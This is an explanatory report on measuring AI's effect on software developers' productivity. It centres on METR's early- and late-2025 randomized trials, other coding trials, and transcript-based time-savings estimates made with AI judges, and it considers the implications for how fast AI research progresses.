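Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. The experts knew how the trial worked, which repositories it included and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. METR paid the experts more for better predictions. The speed-up factors below are approximate because they are converted from an average percentage.

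| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

After doing the work, the developers estimated a speed-up factor about 1.5 times the measured one. Doing the work hardly changed their estimate. One likely reason is that they did each issue only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

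The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long issues actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also had some idea of where AI would help most. AI didn't slow them down on the issues where they expected it to save at least 33% of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected savings shrank. But they overestimated how much AI would help, whether they expected large or small savings.

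Nobody had to use AI, so developers who cared only about speed and knew that AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it. A speed-up factor well below 1x therefore requires developers either to misjudge how AI affects their speed or to get some other benefit from it.

### Where the time went

To find out what the developers were doing, METR had people with programming experience watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label each activity to within about ten seconds. After dropping recordings that were broken, involved cheating or didn't match the reported time, it had usable labels for 74 issues.

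With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often. One developer said he spent the waiting time on Twitter, while another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

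These shares are rough. The labellers started with the shortest recordings, so long issues are underrepresented, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review.

The recordings also show that developers used no AI in about 16% of the cases where they were allowed to. They used AI in 3 of 54 recorded cases where they weren't supposed to, at least once by accident. Both made the two conditions more alike, so the slowdown on issues where developers actually used AI may have been a little larger than 19%.

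### What could explain the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, the recordings and comparisons between groups of issues. They had listed 20 in July 2025 and later added the possibility that heavy AI users had declined to take part. They found evidence for five explanations and against six, and could not settle the other ten. They warn that the trial is too small to test so many explanations properly, so even the five are only likely contributors.

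One possible cause of the slowdown is the developers' overoptimism, which would have led them to keep using AI when it didn't help. Another is how well they knew their projects. For the second half of the issues, METR asked developers how familiar they were with each task, and the slowdown was greater on tasks in which they considered themselves experts. A developer who had never used Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when code changes, thought AI had saved him three hours on one issue. AI had much less to add on code that developers had maintained for years.

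The repositories' size and complexity made them harder for AI to work in. Developers said it made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line had to stay for old data to keep working. One developer compared AI to a new contributor to the project.

The fifth likely cause is that the AI's output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and checking a suggestion takes time even if the developer rejects it. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the code away and solved it himself.

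One participant's account shows how several of these causes can combine. He is the sole active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript. He used Cursor's agent to write many similar tests, and it kept ignoring the conventions in the neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. After he refined his prompt, the agent would write three or four good tests, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would have to restart it. He also expected AI to be good at turning web browser standards into code, but the models tended to rely on outdated memories of those standards, and one kept defending a constant it had made up. On the issues he did without AI, he simply wrote the code, in a codebase he knew well.

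#### Explanations the evidence counts against

Becker and colleagues consider six explanations for the slowdown unlikely, most of them possible flaws in the trial. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions also slowed down, so unfamiliarity with Cursor probably doesn't explain the result. Developers rarely cheated, and they rarely went without AI when they were allowed to use it. Alternative calculations suggest that unfinished issues, the way METR measured time and the choice of statistical method don't account for the result either.

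The last of the six is that developers used outdated models. In the labelled recordings with AI allowed, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59% of issues, counting its "thinking" mode, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another 23%. These were close to the best models available at the time.

#### Explanations that remain open

Several developers said that being in a trial led them to use AI more than was sensible. Those who reported using it normally also slowed down, but the groups are too small to show whether overuse contributed to the slowdown. Developers also chose the order of their issues after the random assignment. If they did the issues without AI when they felt fresh, that would make AI look worse, though none reported doing this.

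Developers might also have taken longer because AI led them to do more on each issue. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. If extra work caused the slowdown, developers who said AI had made their issues grow should have slowed down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

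The trial found no clear evidence that developers submitted worse code with AI and had to fix it later. The code looked about equally good in both groups. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on issues with AI and 9 minutes on those without, but this difference could be due to chance. Other possible explanations for the slowdown include the AI's response time and developers not using it as effectively as they could have. Cursor typically had a model generate only a few thousand tokens (pieces of text) per request. Having it write many solutions and pick the best one might have worked better, but the trial didn't test that.

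### Objections and replies

#### Sixteen developers are too few

Each of the 16 developers worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them largely cancel out. The estimated effect is based on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The number of developers therefore matters less than it would if eight had been given AI and the other eight had not.

The AI-allowed issues could still have been harder by chance, a possibility the jsdom maintainer considered himself. Two of his AI-allowed issues each took over four hours, though he had forecast 30 minutes for one and an hour for the other. But his forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with and without AI. A bug he expected to fix in 20 minutes without AI took six minutes. The confidence interval accounts for this kind of variation, and he concluded that he should trust the statistics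 over his own second-guessing.

It is harder to generalize from these 16 people to other developers. The reported interval doesn't account for the chance that another 16 would have responded differently. When Becker and colleagues simulated drawing new developers as well as new issues, they got a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at +2%, so a wider one could easily include no effect. About a quarter of the participants seem to have worked faster with AI, so a different group might have had a noticeably different average.

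#### The developers hadn't learned to use the tool

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. METR gave them a short live training session and occasional tips afterwards. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Willison (2025) suspects that the trial mainly measured developers who were still early in a steep learning curve.

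Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to him that earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers who had no more experience with their tools than the trial's participants. Nearly all of the participants had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and before the result came out, most people regarded prompting as the skill that mattered. The expert forecasters knew the developers had little experience with Cursor and still predicted a large speed-up. Rush added that people who use AI all the time may get worse at working without it, so they would show a bigger speed-up in a trial even if AI helped them no more than it helps anyone else.

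The trial data offer little support for the idea that developers slowed down because they were still learning to use Cursor. Those who had used it before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Willison pointed to the only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience, who took roughly 25% less time with AI (a speedup of about 1.33x). After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. With his issues included, the estimate for the experienced group falls to roughly no effect.

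Two people are far too few to rule out a skill that takes hundreds of hours to learn, and Rush agrees that the trial can't address that. Some techniques may take a while to discover. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) passes on advice from Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, to start new chats often, match the model to the task and set firm limits on time spent with AI. The jsdom maintainer, who had little experience with coding agents, didn't think a lack of skill was the main problem. He found agent mode easy to learn and thought the size of the codebase, his own expertise and the unreliable output mattered more.

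#### The projects were unusually hard for AI

Becker and colleagues agree with this objection, since three of the five likely causes they give for the slowdown are the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the repositories and the projects' unwritten rules. They say their result is compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. Willison finds familiarity the most convincing single explanation, though Rush warns against picking one favourite from a long list.

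High standards for code probably contributed to the slowdown too. Reviewers on these projects expect tests, documentation and a consistent style, and every developer said they submitted only high-quality work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested AI agents from the same period on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it was, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was generally poor. A developer can skip much of the cleanup if the code only has to run once, so the same AI output might save time on one project and waste it on another.

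#### Speed isn't everything

Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been willing to trade some speed for easier work. The jsdom maintainer found having an agent write repetitive tests more fun than writing them himself, though he didn't think it was faster. This is a real benefit, and over months it might let people work longer or take on dull jobs they would otherwise avoid, but a trial that measures hours per issue can't detect these effects.

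A related limitation is how people used AI at the time. The jsdom maintainer worked with a single agent on one task at a time, so he was held up whenever it got stuck. He thinks he would do better by writing detailed instructions for all of his AI-allowed issues, starting an agent on each, and reviewing their work in turn. An agent that took half an hour to find a file would then barely delay him. We can learn almost nothing from the trial about this way of working.

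### How far it applies to AI researchers

METR ran the trial partly to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and it preferred repositories relevant to that field. At least 40 of the 246 issues came from machine-learning projects: flair, scikit-learn, gpt-neox and transformers. That is too few to estimate a separate effect for machine-learning issues. In addition, these projects are tools, and fixing a bug in a tool is different from running an experiment with it.

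Some features of the trial probably carry over to a frontier AI company. The company's engineers are skilled, and many will know its code very well. Its shared code for training models may well be large and full of unwritten rules, and a subtle bug in it can ruin an expensive experiment. For work on this code, early-2025 tools could have disappointed staff for the same reasons they disappointed the developers in the trial.

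AI looks more useful for other parts of the job. Researchers write new code to test an idea, often in a hurry, and may throw it away afterwards. They also make one-off charts and try methods they haven't used before. These tasks lack the strict review and years of familiarity that seem to have made AI unhelpful in the trial. AI company staff may also have had more practice with the tools, and access to better ones, than the trial's developers.

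The trial didn't cover most of a researcher's other work. It left out even the design discussions and code reviews that are part of open-source development, and nothing in it corresponded to choosing experiments, interpreting results or waiting for chips.

Even if the result applied to all coding at an AI company, it would have only a small effect on the progress multiplier. In the earlier example, replacing the 3x speed-up on coding with 0.84x gives a labour uplift of 0.91x and a progress multiplier of about 0.96x. The ends of the confidence interval give progress multipliers of about 0.91x and just under 1x. METR's bounds on value uplift are not useful here, because the developers didn't notice that AI slowed them down.

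A multiplier of 0.96x is a poor estimate for any AI company, even in early 2025, because it assumes that AI slowed the company's staff on new experiment code as much as it slowed the developers on their old repositories. The trial is better evidence against high estimates from that time. Anyone who claimed that AI made expert programmers 1.5x as fast in early 2025 would have to explain why 16 of them got slower on code they knew well.

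## Other randomized trials and the shrinking no-AI comparison group

METR's slowdown surprised people partly because earlier randomized trials had found gains. In the best-known one, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. About half could use GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 mainly suggested the next few lines of code. The Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a 55.8% reduction in time, or a speed-up of about 2.3x. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 21% to 89% less time, or a speed-up of 1.3x to 9x. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), a study of two AI software projects, mistakenly calls the result a 55.8% productivity increase.

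Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. They gave randomly selected developers a code-completion assistant and counted the tasks developers finished in their normal work. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article on the published study, gives the combined result as 26.08% more tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46% more, or 1.06x to 1.46x. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

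Google tested its own AI tools in the summer of 2024 (Paradis et al., 2024). It gave 96 of its engineers the same complex task, modelled on real work at the company, and let a random half use three internal AI features. The best estimate is that AI reduced the time taken by about 21%, a 1.27x speedup, though the interval is again wide.

A more recent trial, reported in January 2026 by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, found no clear gain in speed. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers had to learn Trio, a Python library new to them. Those who could ask an AI chat assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI group also scored lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, averaging 50%, against 67% for those who worked without AI. A company that measured only how fast its staff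 finished such tasks would miss this loss of learning, which could slow them down later.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of developers' productivity, ten of them randomized. Half of the 14 took place in a laboratory, and Copilot was the most common tool.

### Why other trials found gains

Peng and colleagues found a large gain and METR a loss, even though METR's developers used much better tools in early 2025 than the 2022 version of Copilot. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Researchers who set a task have to choose one that a stranger can finish in an hour or two, so the instructions contain nearly everything a programmer or an AI model needs to know. Peng and colleagues asked for a small web server, and many programmers have written these and published their code, which gave the model plenty of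 examples to learn from. METR's developers worked on large projects with unwritten rules that they knew but the AI didn't.

Experience matters for a similar reason. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial of how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, cites another study in which participants with AI finished tasks 42.3% faster and those less proficient in Python benefited most. An assistant can save a beginner a long search for a command that an expert may already know. The company trials are therefore a poor guide to how much senior researchers gain, at least in the code they know best.

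Some of the difference may come from counting output instead of timing work. A developer who uses AI might split one large pull request into two small ones, which would double the count even if the work took just as long. People might also enjoy coding more with an assistant and spend more of the week on it, leaving less time for work that nobody counted. Finished code doesn't always become finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a non-randomized study of 718 firms, found that gains in coding only partly carried over to software output because code review became a bottleneck. METR avoided some of these problems by having developers list their issues before it assigned each issue to a condition.

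Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used only five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

Even trials with the same design can give different results with different participants. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the range of results that a repeat of METR's early-2025 trial might produce if effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Its 95% range for a new trial runs from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, which is a speedup of 2.2x to 0.34x (a slowdown). That amount of variation may not be right for programming. If it is roughly right, though, METR's slowdown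 and a gain as large as the one Peng and colleagues found could both be correct for the people and tasks involved.

### METR's trial of late-2025 tools

To see how the effect was changing, METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that they were unreliable. The data come from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. The median developer had ten years of experience.

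The method was mostly the same as before, but METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers.

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, a speed-up of 1.22x. The 95% interval runs from 38% less time (1.61x) to 9% more (0.92x). The new developers took 4% less time, a speed-up of 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less (1.18x) to 9% more (0.92x). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

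The speed-up factor for returning developers is about 1.45 times the 0.84x that METR found in early 2025. If we treat the trials as independent, a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.05 to 2.0, so the change is larger than chance alone would usually produce. But the comparison is imperfect because it sets all 16 original developers against the ten who came back, and the tasks and pay also differed between the trials.

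The new developers' small gain is also strange. Their projects included small and new ones, where METR had expected AI to be more useful than in old repositories with a million lines of code. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference in their estimates may be due to chance. But the new developers' estimate would also be low if the people who gain most from AI had stopped signing up.

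If coding is half of a researcher's work and the labour exponent is 0.5, as before, the 1.22x speedup converts to a progress multiplier of about 1.05x, with a range of 0.98x to 1.11x. The new developers' 1.04x converts to 1.01x. These figures assume that AI company staff gained as much from AI on their own code as open-source developers did, and that the trial measured that gain correctly. METR doubts the second assumption.

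### The missing developers and tasks

METR's main worry is that people had become reluctant to work without AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without it, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. One developer from the first trial wrote that he was torn because he wanted to help update the data but really liked using AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The people who refused probably had the highest expectations of AI, so the trial lost many of the developers AI might have sped up the most.

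Developers who did take part could hold back individual tasks, and between 30% and 50% told METR that they had done so because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The random draw could have forbidden AI on any issue he submitted, so leaving these out was sensible for him, but it removed 10x speed-ups from the data.

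The early-2025 trial had this problem too. One of its developers later said that he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. But such choices probably affected fewer tasks then, because developers lost less by working without AI.

Randomization can't correct for any of this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. The estimate can therefore be right for those tasks but much too low for the developers' work as a whole.

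The size of the underestimate depends on how much work developers held back. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks and makes the held-back tasks 10x faster. If the held-back tasks would have filled 10% of the developer's time before AI, the overall speed-up is 1.14x, not much above the measured 1.04x. If they would have filled 30%, it is 1.42x. METR says that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But its survey counted developers who held back at least some tasks, and calculating the bias requires knowing how much of their time those tasks would have filled.

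Once tasks were in the trial, some developers were less likely to finish them if they couldn't use AI. One developer finished none of his no-AI tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are taking longest, the remaining no-AI times look too short, and AI looks less useful than it is. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made all of these problems worse because it compensated developers less for giving up AI, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

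Coding agents also made it hard to record how long tasks take. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finishes. If two such tasks overlap completely and the developer finishes both in an hour, recording an hour for each would count that hour twice. Recording only the minutes spent typing prompts and checking code would avoid this, but developers who keep switching between tasks may not remember those minutes accurately.

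METR judges that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers, but some of the problems could make the estimates too high. Some developers said that whether they could use AI affected the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. If their work was less thorough with AI, part of the time saved came from lower quality. Others had begun to choose tasks that suited agents, so the hours saved on those tasks could overstate the gain in value.

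METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states the result more strongly than the original post, saying the new data suggest that recent models materially speed up developers. In the original post, METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. METR's belief that developers had become faster is based partly on conversations with them, and developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI was speeding them up.

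### A closer look at the late-2025 data

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous writer TFD used METR's published data to check whether some tasks or developers had much larger gains than others. TFD first estimated the overall effect with a regression much like METR's, then compared tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour with all other tasks.

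To compare developers, TFD used a model that estimates an average effect and how far each developer departs from it. The model pulls individual estimates towards the average, especially for developers with few tasks, so that a few chance results are less likely to make someone appear to benefit unusually from AI.

| Part of the data | Change in time with AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| All developers and tasks | −6% | 1.06x |
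| Tasks with an expected saving of less than an hour | −5% | 1.05x |
| Tasks with an expected saving of at least an hour | −12% | 1.14x |
| Developer with the largest estimated gain | −25% | 1.33x |
| TFD's rough allowance for missing tasks and developers | −20% | 1.25x |

The pattern fits METR's explanation because AI helped more on tasks where developers expected it to save more time, and those are the tasks they would be most tempted to hold back. But the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals. The cut-off is also based on expected time saved rather than speed-up, so it would include a ten-hour task that AI shortens by 10% but exclude a half-hour task that AI finishes in a minute.

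The last row of the table is an estimate of how much the missing data could matter. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that savings on the missing tasks exceeded those on the observed tasks by the difference between 12% and 5%. Averaging observed and missing tasks gives a saving of roughly 10%. Applying the same adjustment to the developer with the largest gain gives just under 30%, and the average of the two is about 20%.

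TFD says that no such method can truly correct for the missing data, and that its choices deliberately lean towards a large speed-up. Half is a generous guess for the share of missing tasks. But the assumed time savings on those tasks may be too small, because they are based on tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI. A task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without has a time saving of 90%, far outside the range in the table. So the true effect could be larger than 1.25x, even though TFD meant that as a high estimate.

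### Designs that need less work without AI

Along with the results, METR listed six other ways to study AI's effect on productivity, three of them experiments. The simplest is to make the trial shorter and more intense, and perhaps pay more. A developer who won't give up AI for months of ordinary work might do so for two days at a high rate. That should bring back some of the missing people and tasks and make it easier to check that participants follow the rules. But a short trial can't include a project that takes weeks, and it may measure people who have become slow at working without AI before they have had time to readjust. Developers will also need higher pay to work without AI as they gain more from it.

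METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, as the company trials of Copilot did. Developers who can use AI on every task have no reason to hold any back. But those who sign up would risk losing AI for all of their tasks instead of half, so METR expects even more of the keenest AI users to stay away. Such a trial is also less precise, because differences in skill between developers no longer cancel out. With 57 developers split into two groups, a few very fast people in one group could hide the effect of AI or create a false one. Cui and colleagues could accept this loss of precision because they had thousands of developers, most of whom had never relied on an AI assistant.

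The third experiment gives everybody the same task. Participants don't choose the work, so they can't hold any of it back, and researchers can judge all the results by the same standard, which solves the problem of people doing more or less thorough work with AI. But it shares the weakness of the web server trial, because the result depends on which task the researchers pick and participants don't have years of experience with the code. METR's original design was new because it used developers' own work.

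Even with a fixed task, researchers must find people to do it without AI. METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (research note, November 2026), avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both Anthropic models, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model.) Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

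This result compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast on this task as they would have been without AI, Fable 5 made them about 2.7x as fast, but if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8x, Fable 5 made them only about 1.4x as fast. Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the speed-ups together, but they would still need at least one comparison with unaided people to work out the speed-up over no AI.

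The choice of task affects the 1.8x too. The first few improvements to a slow script usually speed it up the most, and later ones are harder to find. If people with Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last three hours, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like three hours saved. The pilot also counted only active human time. An agent may keep working while its user does something else, so a project could need far less of a person's attention without finishing much sooner. The progress multiplier also depends on when a result arrives.

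Still, the task is closer to AI research than anything in the earlier trials. No randomized trial seems to have compared people doing machine-learning research with and without AI. Running one at a frontier company would require some researchers to give up tools they value highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Those are opinions, but researchers who hold them are unlikely to volunteer for the no-AI group, and their managers are unlikely to approve it.

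*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper way to follow the trend. Each time a new model came out, engineers would use it on a standard set of 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. The post's cost estimate is about $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in a field such as AI research. Each round would need different engineers, because anyone who had seen a task before would be much faster. Using two or three engineers per task would make the results more reliable but raise the cost proportionally. The tasks would also need replacing once agents could do them alone, because they could no longer show any further time savings.

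METR's other three options let everyone keep using AI, but they don't randomly assign who uses it. One is to observe how developers already use AI. By February 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, a METR researcher had analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code. Another is to ask people, and in May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. These methods can include heavy users who refuse to join a trial, and transcripts can show when someone runs several agents at once. Neither method measures what the same people would have done without AI, so researchers have to estimate that or ask the workers to imagine it.

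The last option is to test what agents can do on their own. This needs no human participants during the test and is easy to repeat, but an agent that does well on the test may not save its user any time. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A developer would have to fix those solutions or start again, and the benchmark score doesn't include that time.

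METR has also studied acceleration without a trial. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. This approach covers the people and work most relevant to the progress multiplier, including people who would never agree to work without AI. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

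## Time savings estimated from work transcripts

A transcript of someone working with AI contains what the person typed and what the AI did in response. It doesn't reveal how long the same work would have taken by hand, so researchers have another AI model, called the judge, read the transcript and estimate that time. They then calculate

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

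If a programmer makes a change in two hours with Claude Code and the judge estimates it would have taken six hours without it, the factor is 3x. The factor measures uplift on new tasks, so it will usually exceed the gain in value.

### Estimates from chat conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speed-up. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images (1.25x) to about 96% for a curriculum that took 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours (about 25x).

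Randomized trials have usually found much smaller time savings. Anthropic lists trials with savings between 14% and 56% (1.16x to 2.3x), and mentions that some work got slower. The trials often tested older models, but the transcripts also leave out the time people spend after the conversation checking the answer, correcting it and fitting it into their work.

To estimate the effect on the US economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by wages and by Claude's estimate of how much of the job the task takes up, and assumed no gain on tasks missing from their sample. They calculated that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if everyone adopted the existing models over ten years. In METR's simplified version of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work,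 weighted by wages, and it makes that work 5x faster. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the total gain is 0.11 × ln 5, a little over 17%, or a speed-up of about 1.2x.

The 11% is based on the tasks people did before AI, which would normally make it a cautious estimate. METR thinks it is still probably too high, because each O*NET task covers several different tasks, and people can shift their time among them.

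Suppose an office worker without AI spends ten hours a week writing, nine on documents that AI can't speed up and one on simple memos that AI makes 5x faster to write. With AI, the worker still writes for ten hours but spends five of them on memos. Every memo in the transcripts has a 5x speed-up, and writing takes up the same share of the week as before, so the method estimates a 5x speed-up for all of the writing. But AI would have shortened the original ten hours of work only to 9.2, a speed-up of 1.09x, and the extra memos may be worth very little. METR points out that with enough substitution of this kind, the transcripts can show an arbitrarily large speed-up even when the gain in value is arbitrarily small.

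*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) tried other elasticities between O*NET tasks, but according to METR it still assumed one speed-up for everything within a group. When the calculation included Claude's own estimate of how often it succeeded, the gain fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for tasks on Claude.ai and to 1.0 for tasks that came mostly from businesses (Anthropic, 2026).

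In the same report, Claude succeeded about half the time on Claude.ai tasks that would take a person around 19 hours. On METR's benchmark, which uses a fixed set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, had a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks. The difference gives an idea of how selective users are, since they tend to bring tasks they expect to work. They can also break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way.

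### METR's study of its own staff

METR's February 2026 transcript study covers only seven people, all technical staff at METR. But their work is closer to AI research, and METR could measure how long they spent on it instead of relying on a model's estimate. The seven produced 5,305 Claude Code transcripts in January 2026, not counting confidential ones.

GPT-4o first shortened the long transcripts by summarizing what the agent did, while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then sorted the requests into successes and failures and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. METR told it to count no time for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that only the agent would have made. If a user asked for one feature and then asked for a different one instead, only the second counted.

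METR estimated the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person wrote to three agents during it. This estimate is rough because a five-second reply counts as ten minutes, while half an hour of reading code without typing may count as nothing. The hours an agent spends working alone don't count either.

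METR calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day. The overall estimates for the seven people range from 2.1x to 11.6x, with a median of 3.9x. Allowing for day-to-day variation widens the range to about 1.5x to 13x.

### How well AI judges estimate human time

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

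METR compares this with an earlier test in which Tamkin and McCrory had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate how long 1,000 tasks from open-source projects' issue trackers would take. Claude's estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with the times developers recorded, or 0.48 after it had seen ten examples. The developers' own estimates reached 0.67. METR's 0.83 isn't directly comparable with these figures, because it measures how well the judge agrees with people's estimates rather than with recorded times. A judge could match those estimates perfectly and still be no more accurate than they are. In the earlier test, Claude also saw only the title and description of each task, while METR's judge saw the resulting code.

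Correlation also can't detect a consistent error. If a judge doubled all of its estimates, the correlation would stay the same, but every time savings factor would double. METR's judge gave longer times than the humans did in most of the 34 cases. In the issue-tracker test, Claude also tended to overestimate, mainly on short tasks, but it underestimated long ones.

Human estimates can be too low as well. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who did them took more than 18. They spent some of the extra time following the benchmark's rules and preparing presentations. So a judge's estimate isn't necessarily wrong if it's longer than a person's.

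METR thinks the estimates are good enough to tell whether someone's time savings factor is closer to 1x, 10x or 100x. But because the errors are twofold to threefold, the estimates can't reliably distinguish 2x from 4x, and most estimates of the labour uplift at AI companies differ by about that much.

### Why the true gain is probably smaller

METR calls each person's factor a soft upper bound on how much AI raised their productivity. One reason is task substitution. Of the eight pull requests that a staff member reviewed to check the judge, 3.5 were work they wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If that extra work were worthless, a time savings factor of 4x would mean a real gain of only 2.1x. It was presumably worth something, so the real gain would be between 2.1x and 4x. Anthropic's staff also say they do some work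 only because they have AI.

The judge estimates the time a generic experienced engineer would need, but someone who has done similar work for years may need half as long, which would make the factor twice as high as it should be. The judge also tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Because it evaluates each transcript separately, it can give credit for work that the user undid in a later session.

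As a further check, METR asked several of the staff at the end of a workday how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All of their answers were below the judge-based estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This suggests that the estimate is too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

Even an accurate time-savings factor would apply only to the time people spend with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with it for four hours at 4x and spends the other four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the coding would take 16 hours and the meetings would still take four, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of 2.5x.

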